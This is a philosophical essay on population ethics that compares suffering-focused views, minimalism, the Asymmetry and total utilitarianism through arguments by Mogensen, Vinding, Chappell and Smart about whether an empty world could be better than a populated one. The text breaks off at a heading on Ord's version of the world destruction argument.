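A theory can also rank an empty world above a populated one without giving priority to suffering. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount from the welfare of each life before adding up the results. Its defenders want to avoid Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. With a critical level of 2, a billion people whose lives are each worth 1 make the world worse by a billion, even if none of them ever suffers. Mogensen points out that the welfare of most animals is probably below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. If so, the theory implies that the world would be better without them, even if their lives are worth living.

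### When no amount of happiness is enough

Lexical negative utilitarianism compares suffering first and considers happiness only to break a tie. It therefore ranks a painless world of ten billion flourishing lives above an empty world, since neither contains suffering and only the first contains happiness. A single pinprick would reverse this ranking. Ord imagines a person in a utopia who pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and finds that the smell of the rose more than makes up for it. The lexical view still ranks this utopia below an empty world.

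Threshold views avoid that result because they allow happiness to outweigh small pains. They rank the mixed world below an empty one if the thousand tortured lives cross the threshold, as I assume in the table. This kind of view is older than the name "negative utilitarianism". According to Knutsson (2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius held a form of consequentialism on which goods cannot counterbalance certain evils, and in 1955 he raised the objection about destroying the world against his own theory. This casts some doubt on Ord's remark that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) also complains that Ord's essay makes strong claims without the caveats they need.

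Ord's best argument against thresholds concerns continuity. It uses a long series of pains that runs from extreme agony down to a pinprick, with each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the one below it, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. A happy year can outweigh a pinprick, so enough happiness should be able to outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of thresholds apparently has to say that somewhere in the series a barely noticeable increase in pain makes things infinitely worse. *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point with scalding water cooled a little at a time until it is merely unpleasant.

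The post also quotes a reply by Knutsson, who suggests that each further amount of happiness might add less value than the one before. Suppose the value of total happiness approaches 100 but never reaches it, and one episode of torture counts for −150. No amount of happiness could outweigh the torture, even though the badness of pain never jumps suddenly. Ord had allowed for something like this but found it very unintuitive, and the figures show why. If a pinprick counts for −0.01, then once existing happiness has contributed 99.99, no further happiness can make up for one more pinprick. Ten thousand pinpricks would also make any world worse than an empty one. Defenders of a threshold can therefore avoid the jump this way, but they must accept that adding a second utopia to a first would be worth almost nothing.

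Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, notes an objection by the philosopher Michael Huemer that lexical theories have absurd implications when outcomes are uncertain. If nothing can outweigh torture, it is hard to say what could outweigh a one in a billion chance of it. Several philosophers have proposed rules for such cases, and we need one before we can use a threshold view to compare an empty world with a future that will probably be good.

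### When nothing is good in itself

Absolute negative utilitarianism ranks an empty world above a populated one only if the populated world contains some suffering. If it contains none, the theory ranks the two equally, though many people will find even that indifference absurd.

The same is true of minimalist views, on which one outcome is better than another only because it contains fewer bads. These views differ about what the bads are. On tranquilism, only bad experiences count, and the ideal is a mind with no craving for its experience to change. On other versions, as the Center for Reducing Suffering explains, things outside a person's experience can make her worse off, including a premature death that frustrates her preferences or ruins her life's projects. This kind of minimalist can rank a world that was always empty above ours and still count the painless death of everyone now living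 as a great loss.

Antifrustrationism is a minimalist view about preferences. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) assumes that the value of a world depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. If a drug makes you long for a glass of water and you immediately get one, you are exactly as well off as before. Flourishing people have many satisfied preferences, but on this theory those preferences do not make their world better than an empty one.

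Antifrustrationism can even rank a painless world below an empty one. Suppose a woman lives happily, never suffers, and wants people to read her novel after her death. If nobody does, her preference is frustrated. Antifrustrationists therefore treat a painless world as equal to an empty one only if everyone in it gets everything they want.

In *Three types of negative utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2013) considers absolute, threshold and weak versions and says he does not need to choose between them because their practical conclusions are roughly the same. They may agree about which suffering to relieve first, but they disagree about a painless utopia. A weak version that gives suffering only slightly more weight than happiness can also rank the actual world above an empty one when the other two rank it below.

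### Mogensen's argument for a limit

Mogensen derives a version of the threshold view from principles that many people accept. He does not endorse the conclusion, but wants to find out what we would have to give up to avoid it.

The argument concerns whole lives, each with a level of lifetime welfare. A life is worth living if that level is above zero and not worth living if it is below zero. Three principles govern how we compare populations.

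- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Separability: adding the same unaffected people to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result.

Mogensen also uses two premises about bad lives. The first is that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. Tim Mulgan called the opposing claim, that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion people in unrelieved agony, the "Reverse Repugnant Conclusion". Most people who find that claim repugnant will accept the first premise. The second premise is that, for any number of good lives, enough bad lives would outweigh them, even if each bad life is only slightly bad.

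The derivation first shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life (t) is at least as good as some number k of slightly bad lives (b), such as a million.

1. Add another t to both sides. By separability, 2t is at least as good as kb + t.
2. Go back to the original comparison and add kb to both sides. Now t + kb is at least as good as 2kb.
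3. By transitivity, 2t is at least as good as 2kb.
4. Repeat until there are ten billion tortured lives. They turn out to be at least as good as ten billion times k slightly bad lives, which contradicts the first premise.

The supposition must therefore be false, and by completeness a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

By the second premise, however many blissful lives are added to an existing population, adding some number of slightly bad lives along with them would make the whole addition a change for the worse. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives, so replacing them with it makes the addition worse still. Therefore, no number of blissful lives can make up for adding one tortured life.

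Mogensen thinks the biggest problem with this conclusion is that it appears to favour extinction, because it is virtually certain that somebody in the future will live such a life. He mentions two ways to soften this problem. One is to set the level of torture so low that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. The other is to note that the conclusion is only about which populations are better, so there may be separate, strong reasons to preserve humanity.

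Mogensen's argument concerns lifetimes, so it also covers fewer cases than Crisp's reflections on an hour of torture. A woman who endures that hour and then has sixty good years may well have a life worth living. Mogensen's conclusion does not imply that her existence is a loss, but a threshold for episodes of suffering might.

### What it costs to reject the premises

Mogensen can't take seriously giving up transitivity. Giving up separability would mean that whether to add people could depend on other people we can't affect. For example, on the view that we should maximise average welfare, the case for having a child is weaker if the ancient Egyptians lived very well. Parfit thought it absurd that research in Egyptology could be relevant to that decision.

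Mogensen finds it more plausible to give up completeness, the claim that for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. But the other principles still imply that there is some number of tortured lives that no amount of bliss can make up for. That number could be ten billion. Mogensen cites an estimate that puts the expected number of future people at 10²⁸, so ten billion would be reached if one future person in a billion billion had such a life. Without completeness, a future with even one tortured life cannot be at least as good as no future at all.

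Anyone who rejects the first premise can accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion instead. Classical utilitarians do, since they think enough small losses add up to more than any large one. Some philosophers do not find the conclusion repugnant, and a common explanation for why it might seem so is that we cannot imagine very large numbers. Vinding's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* (2022) counters that we may neglect intensity, and so fail to grasp how bad extreme suffering is. Both failures seem likely, and they push our judgments in opposite directions.

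One can also reject both the first premise and the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion by saying that large groups of tortured lives and slightly bad lives cannot be ranked against each other. Mogensen shows that if adding a life not worth living always makes things worse, this position requires giving up completeness. This position also implies that the instant end of all sentient life would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however many blissful lives it also contained.

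The remaining option is to reject the second premise and say that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. One theory that allows this gives each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. We add each score separately, compare the deep totals first and use the trivial totals only to break ties. Suppose an excellent life scores (1, 0), a slightly bad life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−100, 0). The tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives, as the first premise requires. But 101 excellent lives can outweigh it, because their combined deep total with the tortured life is 1, which is above zero.

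This seems to me the least objectionable option, since few people have a settled opinion about lives that are only just not worth living. It is still hard to accept, because it implies that one excellent life would justify a trillion lives that the people living them would have been slightly better off without.

The second premise also affects how we judge the actual world. American farms raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, most of which lived less than two months. Two agricultural economists, Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, concluded that these birds have lives worth living, and Mogensen expects that the economists are not far off if they are wrong. If the second premise is true, there could easily be enough such animals to make the world bad overall, whereas if it is false, an optimist can say that no number of them outweighs the best human lives.

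### Vinding's reply

Magnus Vinding replied in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*. His main point is that Mogensen's conclusion compares tortured lives only with good lives, and not with other bad things such as murder, violations of rights or the frustration of people's wish to go on living. Someone could hold both that no happiness outweighs torture and that killing everyone would be terrible enough to outweigh the torture it prevented.

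This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Mogensen's conclusion favours a massacre. It is a much weaker reply to the claim that the conclusion favours an empty world, because people could also die out by choosing not to have children. Vinding accepts that such an ending might be better than continuing if it prevented vast amounts of unbearable suffering. The badness of death does not obviously count in favour of survival either. As he notes, everyone dies eventually, and earlier extinction would probably mean fewer deaths in total. A defender of survival would have to rely on what is wrong with killing people or thwarting their plans, or on a hopeful forecast that humanity will end extreme suffering.

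Vinding also asks whether we should trust the intuition that extinction would be bad. Evolution may have given us what the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls an existence bias, which favours continued existence almost no matter what. But evolution also shaped our horror of pain, so the same doubt could apply to the intuitions that support Vinding's view.

Philosophers also disagree about Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child. Some take our sympathy for the citizens who leave as evidence that happiness can't make up for such suffering. Mogensen thinks this sympathy is a reaction to the wrong done to the child. Walking away doesn't help the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit. When he imagines the child in a distant country, where nobody uses her suffering but relieving it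 would destroy Omelas, he no longer feels that the city's happiness must be given up.

Vinding answers that destroying a city is bad in other ways, and that we may favour the city because it already exists. A fairer test would start with nobody and ask whether to create the citizens and the child together. He adds that the child's misery, though horrific, is mild compared with the worst suffering, so a threshold could lie well beyond it. These changes make the case a better test of the theory, but the story then loses most of its force as evidence for the theory, because few of us have clear intuitions about creating populations from nothing.

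### Does the Asymmetry favour an empty world?

According to the Asymmetry, adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy life does not make it better. The philosopher Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that this view supports extinction. If the last people on Earth had children, a few of their many descendants would surely be miserable. The misery of those few would count against having children, and in Holtug's words "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing".

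Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, denies that this follows. Holtug assumes that adding something neutral to something bad always leaves a bad total, which Johann Frick calls the Decomposition Principle. Mogensen argues that anyone who accepts the Asymmetry already has good reason to reject this principle.

Suppose Afryea has a life worth 5, and we could add Beom-seok with a life worth either 5 or 6. If adding a happy person is "neutral" in the sense that it leaves the world exactly as good as it was, then the two additions are equally good. But the second is better for Beom-seok and worse for nobody. Defenders of the Asymmetry therefore do better to say that a world with an added happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without them.

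| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Outcome 2 adds only lives worth living, so outcome 1 is not better than outcome 2. Outcome 3 contains the same people as outcome 2, and it seems better because Csaba gains 4 while Beom-seok loses only 2. If outcome 1 were better than outcome 3, it would also be better than outcome 2, which it is not. So outcome 1 is not better than outcome 3, even though outcome 3 adds a life not worth living. The philosopher John Broome writes that neutral lives are "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them", and he calls this kind of neutrality greedy.

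The argument depends on how we weigh one person's loss against another's gain. If Beom-seok's −1 becomes −100 and Csaba stays at 5, Beom-seok loses 101 while Csaba still gains only 4, so outcome 3 no longer seems better than outcome 2 and the proof fails. Raising Csaba to 200 restores the proof for someone who simply adds up welfare, but no figure restores it for someone who thinks that no gain to one person can make up for another's torture.

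For someone who adds up welfare, the protection extends only to cases where the added lives have a positive total. She can then imagine the same number of people, all with equally good lives worth living, but with a smaller total. She will think the added lives better than these, so adding them cannot be worse than adding nobody. If the total is zero or negative, no such comparison exists. Whether the Asymmetry favours an empty world over the actual one may therefore depend, as it does for classical utilitarians, on how bad animals' lives are. Mogensen has shown that the Asymmetry alone does not favour extinction, but it may well do so when combined with a threshold or a bleak forecast.

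Greedy neutrality also makes it difficult to say that extinction would be bad. Mogensen considers a case in which Afryea's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and Beom-seok comes into existence at 1. This combines a good change with a neutral one, yet it can't be an improvement, because an outcome in which both have 5 would be better than this one but no better than Afryea living alone at 5. Similarly, someone who thinks that human survival protects art or knowledge may find that adding billions of happy people neutralises this benefit.

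If lives are all that matters, the Asymmetry implies that the mixed world cannot be better than an empty one. A world with only the ten billion happy people is not better than an empty one, and adding a thousand tortured people makes it worse.

Some philosophers reject greedy neutrality. Broome accepts the Decomposition Principle and concludes that adding happy people is not neutral. Frick has more recently suggested that which of two outcomes is better can depend on which others are available, so one cannot always combine comparisons as Mogensen does. Mogensen replies that the outcomes might arise naturally, with nobody choosing between them, and that it would be odd for their ranking to depend on whether somebody could choose. This reply seems fair as long as the question is which worlds are better rather than what anyone should choose.

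Mogensen uses the same reasoning against Benatar's antinatalism, the view that it is wrong or regrettable to bring people into existence. Benatar holds that the pain in a life counts against having been born, while the pleasure gives a person no advantage over never existing. He infers that anyone whose life contains some pain would have been better off never existing. But he also says that a life of mild pleasure without pain is no worse than never existing. A life worth 5 in one period and −1 in the next seems better than a painless life worth 1 in each period, and if so, it can't be worse than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that some pain can ever be worth accepting for greater happiness at another time. That is hard to believe when the pain is mild, but much more plausible when the second period contains torture.

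### Priority in our duties

People can also give suffering priority without ranking worlds at all. Karl Popper inspired negative utilitarianism by writing that human suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a man happier when he is already doing well. Ord reports that when R. N. Smart objected that prioritizing suffering in this way would support destroying the world, Popper replied that he had offered the idea as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, and had never meant it as a criterion of right action.

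The Asymmetry can also be stated as a claim about our reasons for having children. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, describes it as common sense that there is a reason not to create people whose lives would not be worth living, but no reason to create people just because their lives would be good. This implies that some populations are better than others only if we add a theory connecting our reasons for creating people to the value of populations.

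Vinding has proposed two further ways to put suffering first. *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* argues that the virtues can support a focus on reducing suffering even for people who find no guidance in any theory about consequences. *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* says that we should prioritize the interest in avoiding extreme suffering over anything else. If this principle also determines which outcomes are better, it works much like a threshold view and ranks the mixed world below an empty one. If it only determines whom we should help first, a person can accept it and still think the mixed world far better than an empty one.

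## Is a flourishing world better than an empty one?

Only some theories that put suffering first rank a painless world above an empty one. Chappell thinks every acceptable theory must do so. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, he holds that an adequate moral theory must recognise that some things are good in themselves, and that it should at the very least agree that utopia is better than a void.

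### Utopia and a barren rock

Chappell has pressed this point against people who want to avoid the repugnant conclusion. To avoid that conclusion, the philosopher Kieran Setiya appealed to the "intuition of neutrality" in his review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. This is the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Chappell replies that neutrality has an even more repugnant implication. His argument has two premises.

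1. A utopia would be better than a lifeless rock.
2. If the existence of happy people does not make a world better, a utopia would not be better than a lifeless rock.

It follows that the existence of happy people does make a world better. Someone could resist premise 2 by saying that art or knowledge gives a utopia its value, but minimalists can't say this because they think nothing is good in itself. So if premise 1 is true, the argument counts against both minimalists and Setiya.

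Chappell doesn't argue for premise 1. He is writing for people with ordinary views who already accept it and who may think they can accept neutrality without giving anything up. He does not expect to persuade a committed antinatalist, and he admits that argument can't go any further with someone who is content to deny that future good lives have value.

Some readers have objected to this way of arguing. When Chappell counted a theory's sensible implications in its favour, one called the reasoning circular and added that many views once seemed unthinkable and later came to seem obvious. Chappell answered that philosophers ordinarily test a theory by its implications, revising principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. He is right about the method, and his opponents also use it whenever they cite our horror of torture. But the method can't settle a dispute between people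 who disagree about the case being used as the test.

Chappell also says that neutrality would allow a good enough party for people alive now to outweigh the extinction of all future people. He asks us to imagine Cleopatra making this choice two thousand years ago. This objection is less damaging if neutrality is greedy in Broome's sense. For someone who adds up welfare, the party would then be better than the lost future only if it contained more happiness than all the lost lives. In that case, a total utilitarian would choose the party too.

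The example is also hard to judge fairly. We can't picture Cleopatra's choice without picturing our own removal, which feels like a loss, whereas people who never exist lose nothing. As one critic pointed out, you can be glad to be alive without thinking it important to create more people, just as you can be glad to be an introvert without wanting there to be more introverts. A better test would involve strangers who don't exist yet.

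### The apple and the distant colony

Chappell had already described such a case in his 2017 paper "Rethinking the Asymmetry", which Magnus Vinding quotes and criticises in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell’s “Rethinking the Asymmetry”*. You learn that a colony of happy, flourishing people will come into existence in a distant realm that nobody else can reach, unless you pick and eat a particular apple. Chappell thinks you clearly have good reason to leave the apple alone. If so, we can have reason to let people come into existence because their lives would be good, contrary to the Asymmetry.

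The paper's main premise, which Chappell calls Awesome Lives, is that "It is (intrinsically) good or desirable that Awesome Lives come to exist." An awesome life is one of very high quality by whatever standards you think matter, so the premise doesn't assume that only pleasure is good. Someone who cares most about friendship or achievement can imagine a colony rich in those.

Chappell also uses the apple to explain why the Asymmetry appeals to people. Creating an excellent life normally takes enormous effort, including years of care, while avoiding creating a miserable life takes none. We might therefore have a real reason to create happy people but fail to notice it because the burden usually outweighs it. In the example, the burden is giving up one apple. If you feel that you should give it up, you have some evidence that your usual reluctance was about the burden, but if you feel no reason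 to, the explanation gives you no reason to change your view.

### Does anyone love the void for its own sake?

The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that Chappell's objection does not apply to most suffering-focused views. Anyone who thinks happiness is good in itself can prefer a genuine utopia with no extreme suffering to an empty world. Someone who thinks we have a stronger duty to reduce suffering than to create happiness can even hold that happiness is as good as an equal amount of suffering is bad.

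Chappell has a similar way of giving existing people priority. He distinguishes reasons to benefit a particular person from impersonal reasons to want a better world. On his view, we have more reason to give an existing person a lollipop than to create a new person and give them one, because both kinds of reasons apply to the existing person. So he can agree that we should help existing people first without concluding that new happy lives are worth nothing.

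The Center argues that the phrase "valorize the void" misdescribes the minimalists too, because it suggests that they value emptiness for its own sake. They value the absence of suffering, which a populated world could also have. They would count a utopia full of joyful life and free of suffering among the best possible worlds.

This is a good answer to the accusation that minimalists love emptiness. A nurse who wants nobody on the ward to be in pain is equally satisfied if every bed is empty or if every patient is sleeping comfortably, and nobody would accuse her of loving empty beds. But if she also said that it made no difference whether the patients had ever lived, many people would find that disturbing. The minimalist has to say something like this about worlds. She ranks both the utopia and the void among the best worlds, and the joy in the utopia does not raise it above the void. Chappell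 also objects to treating an empty world as equally good, so the complaint still applies to her.

A minimalist is also indifferent between an empty world and a utopia only if the utopia is certain to contain nothing bad, and nobody could be certain of that about a real future. Suppose nobody exists yet, and the choice is between an empty world and a utopia with a one in a million chance that one inhabitant will have one toothache. If only bads count and each extra chance of a bad makes a prospect worse, the empty world is better, because the happiness of the utopia's billions of inhabitants doesn't count in its favour.

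People can also prefer non-existence without giving priority to suffering. Gary Francione and Anna Charlton argue that keeping domesticated animals violates the animals' rights, however well we treat them. They would care for the animals alive today but stop breeding them. Chappell objects that we do not serve an animal's interests by arguing that it should never exist, if it would have a good life and nobody else would be worse off.

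Some readers replied that the pet trade doesn't meet that condition, because it also produces strays, neglect and miserable breeding animals. One added that he would probably rather not exist than live as a companion animal. These replies could show that the actual pet trade does more harm than good. But they don't support the principle Chappell was attacking, which would rule out keeping pets even if every pet had a good life and harmed nobody.

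### Is happiness only relief?

Minimalists can try to make their indifference seem less strange by asking what pleasure is. The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that much of what we call positive experience may be relief from something negative, such as a craving or disturbance. The best state might then be tranquillity, which the Greeks called *ataraxia* and Buddhists associate with nirvana. The Center cites Teo Ajantaival and Lukas Gloor, who have developed such theories from Buddhist and Epicurean ideas. If a happy life is valuable because it is untroubled, an empty world is just as good in that respect, because it contains no trouble either.

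Relief explains many pleasures, including a drink when you are thirsty or a warm room after a walk in the cold. But the argument has to show that all pleasures are good only as relief. If even a few are good apart from any relief they bring, a world could contain enough of them to be better than a void. Philosophy Now's *A Critique of Antinatalism* gives the example of someone who gets a dog and feels deep joy, although she had not been suffering from a lack of company. A defender of the relief theory could say that she had a need she didn't know about. The article objects that if every joy counts as relief from some unnoticed suffering, no experience could be evidence against the theory.

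Minimalists have a better reply, though it weakens their original argument. They can admit that the woman's joy is real and relieves nothing, but still deny that creating someone to feel such joy would improve the world. This is a claim about value, so a psychological example can't refute it. For the same reason, the observation that many pleasures are relief can't establish it. Minimalists must then rely on a direct judgment that joy doesn't make a world better, which is the same kind of judgment they are asking Chappell's readers to give up.

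Chappell also applies neutrality to a single life. If adding happy time to your life were never an improvement, an early death would do you no harm. Most people would choose years of bliss over instant death, so they don't apply neutrality to their own futures. A minimalist can reply that death is bad because it frustrates the desire to go on living, which someone who never exists doesn't have.

A harder case for this reply is a severely depressed child who has temporarily stopped wanting anything but will have a wonderful life if she recovers. Chappell thinks it would plainly be bad for her to die now, even though her death would frustrate no current desire. One objector said it is hard to imagine anyone losing every desire without severe brain damage, since even people in dreamless sleep have desires in the relevant sense. If the child did lose them all, the objector argued, the person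 who later recovered might not be the same child. Chappell answered that her memories, personality and moral beliefs could connect her to her future self while she cared about nothing.

His answer seems right about identity, since we would not usually say that a person had died when she lost interest in everything. A minimalist could still count the desires the child had before she fell ill, but would then need to explain why they matter once the child no longer has them. The simpler explanation is that the child would miss a great deal of happiness. This shows that happiness matters to someone who already exists, but leaves open whether it gives us a reason to create anyone.

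### Vinding's reply to Awesome Lives

Vinding suggests that Awesome Lives seems plausible because we can't help imagining what such people would do for others as friends, doctors and teachers. We are supposed to ignore those effects and ask whether the lives are good in themselves, but the effects may still influence our intuitions. He proposes imagining isolated lives, each spent in its own simulated world with no effect on anyone else, and expects many people to find the premise less plausible then.

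Chappell can answer that the distant colony affects nobody outside it. Its members help one another, but on a minimalist view that help only prevents or relieves troubles that would not have existed without the colony. If we still think the colony should exist, the reason can't be its effects on the rest of us. Vinding's example of isolated lives also removes more than it needs to, because it takes away friendship, which most people think is part of what makes a life go well. A person with no real relationships may have a less awesome life.

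Vinding then asks whether the awesome lives contain anything bad. Even the best real lives include heartbreak, failure, illness and death. If the colonists experience these too, he argues, you might have strong reason to eat the apple, because that would prevent all their troubles and the colony's absence would be a problem for nobody. If they experience nothing bad, we can learn little from the example about having children in the actual world.

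The second half of this dilemma doesn't refute Chappell's argument. The Asymmetry is a general claim about adding good lives, so one painless colony worth creating would refute it. But Vinding is right that such an example can't show that real lives are worth creating. To show that, Chappell needs the further premise that happiness can make up for heartbreak and failure. Most people accept this premise for their own lives, though many would hesitate if the life also included extreme suffering.

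The remark that the colony's absence is a problem for nobody is a version of an older antinatalist argument, which holds that a child who already exists is worse off without good things, whereas a child who never exists is not there to be deprived of them. *Against Anti-natalism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this assumes harm is all that matters. The same reasoning also seems to imply that we have no reason to avoid creating a child whose life would be miserable, since a child who never exists isn't there to enjoy being spared that life. Almost everyone thinks we do have such a reason.

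On views based on conditional interests, it is good for people to have their interests satisfied if they exist, but creating new people with satisfied interests doesn't improve the outcome. Similarly, you should keep the promises you make, but you have no reason to make as many as possible just to keep them. Creating a miserable person is like making a promise you know you will break, so there is a reason not to do it, while declining to create a happy person is like declining to make a promise.

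Chappell sees no deep difference between the two cases. A miserable person would regret that we ignored our reasons not to create her, and a happy person would be glad that we acted on our reasons to create her. A defender of conditional interests can say that complaints and gratitude matter morally in different ways, since nobody has a complaint if we create neither person. This position is coherent, and it is attractive when we think about parents. It is less attractive in the case of the apple, where it implies that the colonists' happiness gives you no reason to forgo a snack.

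Finally, Vinding argues that even if awesome lives are good in themselves, creating them may be wrong while we could use the same resources to prevent extreme suffering. He calls this a practical Asymmetry. As he says, Chappell's paper does not refute it, because the apple example removes competing uses of our resources. But the practical Asymmetry concerns only what to do first, so it is compatible with everything Chappell says about utopia.

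*Population Ethics Without Axiology* rejects the assumption, shared by Chappell and the minimalists, that there is a true theory of value on which some things are good regardless of anyone's interests or goals. It tries to do population ethics without such a theory. Someone who takes this approach doesn't have to say that the void is as good as utopia, because she doesn't think the two can be ranked objectively. She can still want a flourishing future, or help others who want one. Chappell would find this unsatisfying, since he thinks good lives make the universe better whether or not anybody already cares about them.

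### Torture in exchange for small pleasures

The Center for Reducing Suffering also responds that even if indifference between utopia and an empty world is counterintuitive, total utilitarianism has arguably worse implications. Total utilitarianism, which Chappell is sympathetic to, is classical utilitarianism applied to populations of different sizes, so it ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare.

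One of these implications is the "very repugnant conclusion". Compare three worlds.

- The void contains nobody and has a total of 0.
- The utopia contains 10 people, each with a life worth 100, and has a total of 1,000.
- The third world contains 10 people in torment, each with a life worth −100, and 3,000 people with drab lives worth 1 each. Its total is −1,000 + 3,000 = 2,000.

Total utilitarianism ranks the third of these worlds above the other two. It implies that enough drab lives can outweigh any number of lives in torment, however bad those lives are. This differs from the ordinary repugnant conclusion, which involves no torment.

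In the second implication, "creating hell to please the blissful", the people who benefit already have very good lives. Suppose 1,000 people have lives worth 99 and the best possible life is worth 100. Suppose also that we can raise all of them to 100 by creating five people whose lives are worth −100. Raising the 1,000 adds 1,000 to the total and the five new lives subtract 500, so the total rises from 99,000 to 99,500. Total utilitarianism therefore counts this as an improvement.

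Someone who ranks worlds this way but also believes in rights could refuse to create the five people. She would still have to agree that the world would be better with them in it, and many people find even that hard to accept. One critic of Chappell's argument says the trade seems just as bad if everyone involved will live in the distant future, and that raising the compensating lives from drab to blissful doesn't make it acceptable.

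The charge helps minimalists less than it first appears. Suppose the 1,000 people fall short of perfect bliss because each has a mild ache worth 1 unit of suffering. Removing the aches prevents 1,000 units, and creating five people in hell adds only 500. A minimalist who simply adds up suffering must also count the combined change as an improvement. To avoid this conclusion, she needs a further rule, such as that no number of mild aches can be worse than torment. A classical utilitarian could equally add a rule that limits what pleasure can outweigh.

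### Views that avoid both objections

Chappell wants a theory that ranks utopia above both a barren rock and a vast population with drab lives. Total utilitarianism supports only the first ranking. Neutrality supports neither, because it implies that the utopia and the drab world are "on a par", with neither better than the other. He thinks the most promising options are variable value views, on which extra happy lives count for less as their number grows, and perfectionism, on which the best things in life have special importance.

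The table shows how several theories handle a further test, the Center's two examples. On a critical-range view, lives with welfare in some range, say from 0 to 10, make the world neither better nor worse, while lives above that range make it better. "Deep goods first" is the theory that gives each life two scores, one for deep goods and one for trivial pleasures and pains. In the variable-value row, the total value of happiness has an upper limit, but the badness of suffering does not.

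| Theory | Is a painless utopia better than a void? | Can drab lives make up for torment? | Can slightly more bliss make up for torment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak negative utilitarianism | Yes | Yes, with more of them | Yes, with more of it |
| Critical range | Yes | No, the worlds have no ranking | Yes |
| Deep goods first | Yes | No | Yes, if it includes deep goods |
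| Variable value with a limit | Yes | Only up to the limit | Only up to the limit |
| Lexical threshold view | Yes | No | No |
| Minimalist view that adds up bads | No, they are equal | No | No, unless it comes from removing mild pains |

Giving suffering extra weight doesn't solve the problem unless the weight is unlimited. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the ten people in torment subtract 10,000 instead of 1,000. The third world is then better than the utopia if it contains more than 11,000 drab lives, assuming those lives include no suffering. Critical-range views handle the drab lives better, but they still add up gains to people who are already blissful.

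A variable value view avoids both of the Center's examples once the torment is great enough. But like Knutsson's suggestion that further happiness adds less and less value, it also implies that enough torment makes any world worse than an empty one, however many people flourish in it. We could avoid that by limiting the total badness of suffering too, but then the billionth person in torment would make the world almost no worse.

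Only the lexical threshold view gives the wanted answer in all three columns, so someone who holds it can accept Chappell's premise about utopia and also make the Center's charge against him. But the view implies that a world where ten billion people flourish and one lives in torment beyond the threshold is worse than an empty one. Chappell says he strongly disagrees with people who regret the existence of such a near-utopia because of a small proportion of very unhappy lives. The best future we can realistically hope for is a near-utopia, so this disagreement matters more in practice than the one about painless worlds.

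Chappell defends Omelas, Le Guin's city with one neglected child, by supposing that you have an equal chance of being anyone there, including the child. He thinks it would be prudent to gamble on living in the city. His argument also bears on the near-utopia, where your chance of being the one in torment would be one in ten billion. People accept much larger risks of terrible injury whenever they drive to see a friend.

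The argument is a strong reason to doubt that the near-utopia is worse than nothing, but there are two ways to resist it. Some people would refuse the gamble, especially if the alternative were never to exist, since they would then miss nothing. Others would take the gamble but deny that their choice settles how good the world is. A gambler risks a loss for her own possible gain, whereas in the near-utopia ten billion people gain and somebody else bears the whole loss.

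## Would it be a duty to destroy the world?

Someone can think an empty world would be better than ours and still refuse to kill anyone to bring it about. The world destruction argument is directed against people whose theory seems to rule out refusing, because it holds that the right act is always the one with the best outcome.

### Smart's ruler

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page reply to Karl Popper, R. N. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. He calls the example fanciful, though less so than in earlier times. The people now alive will certainly suffer a little before they die of natural causes. The weapon would prevent that suffering and cause none, so under negative utilitarianism, which requires us to minimise suffering, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart assumes we would call this wicked. He adds that an ordinary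 utilitarian can explain why by pointing to the happiness in many of the lives destroyed.

The argument requires negative utilitarianism to be a theory of right action. It doesn't depend on s-risks or a gloomy view of the average life, since one future toothache is enough for it to work.

Smart also applies the theory to single deaths. On this theory, painless killing would benefit the victim, and his family ought to be glad for him. The state could license the painless killing of unwanted children, so long as this did not upset the balance of the population. The killing need not be painless, because the toothache and illness a man would otherwise suffer usually far outweigh the brief misery of a stabbing.

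Smart admits that a ruler who blew up the world might violate Popper's other two principles, to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. But he thinks these principles rest on further reasons, such as the misery that tyranny causes in the long run, which could not occur after the explosion. He adds that anyone who took reducing suffering seriously would let it override the other two principles. That does not follow, because a person can take a principle very seriously without letting it win every conflict.

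### Ord's version

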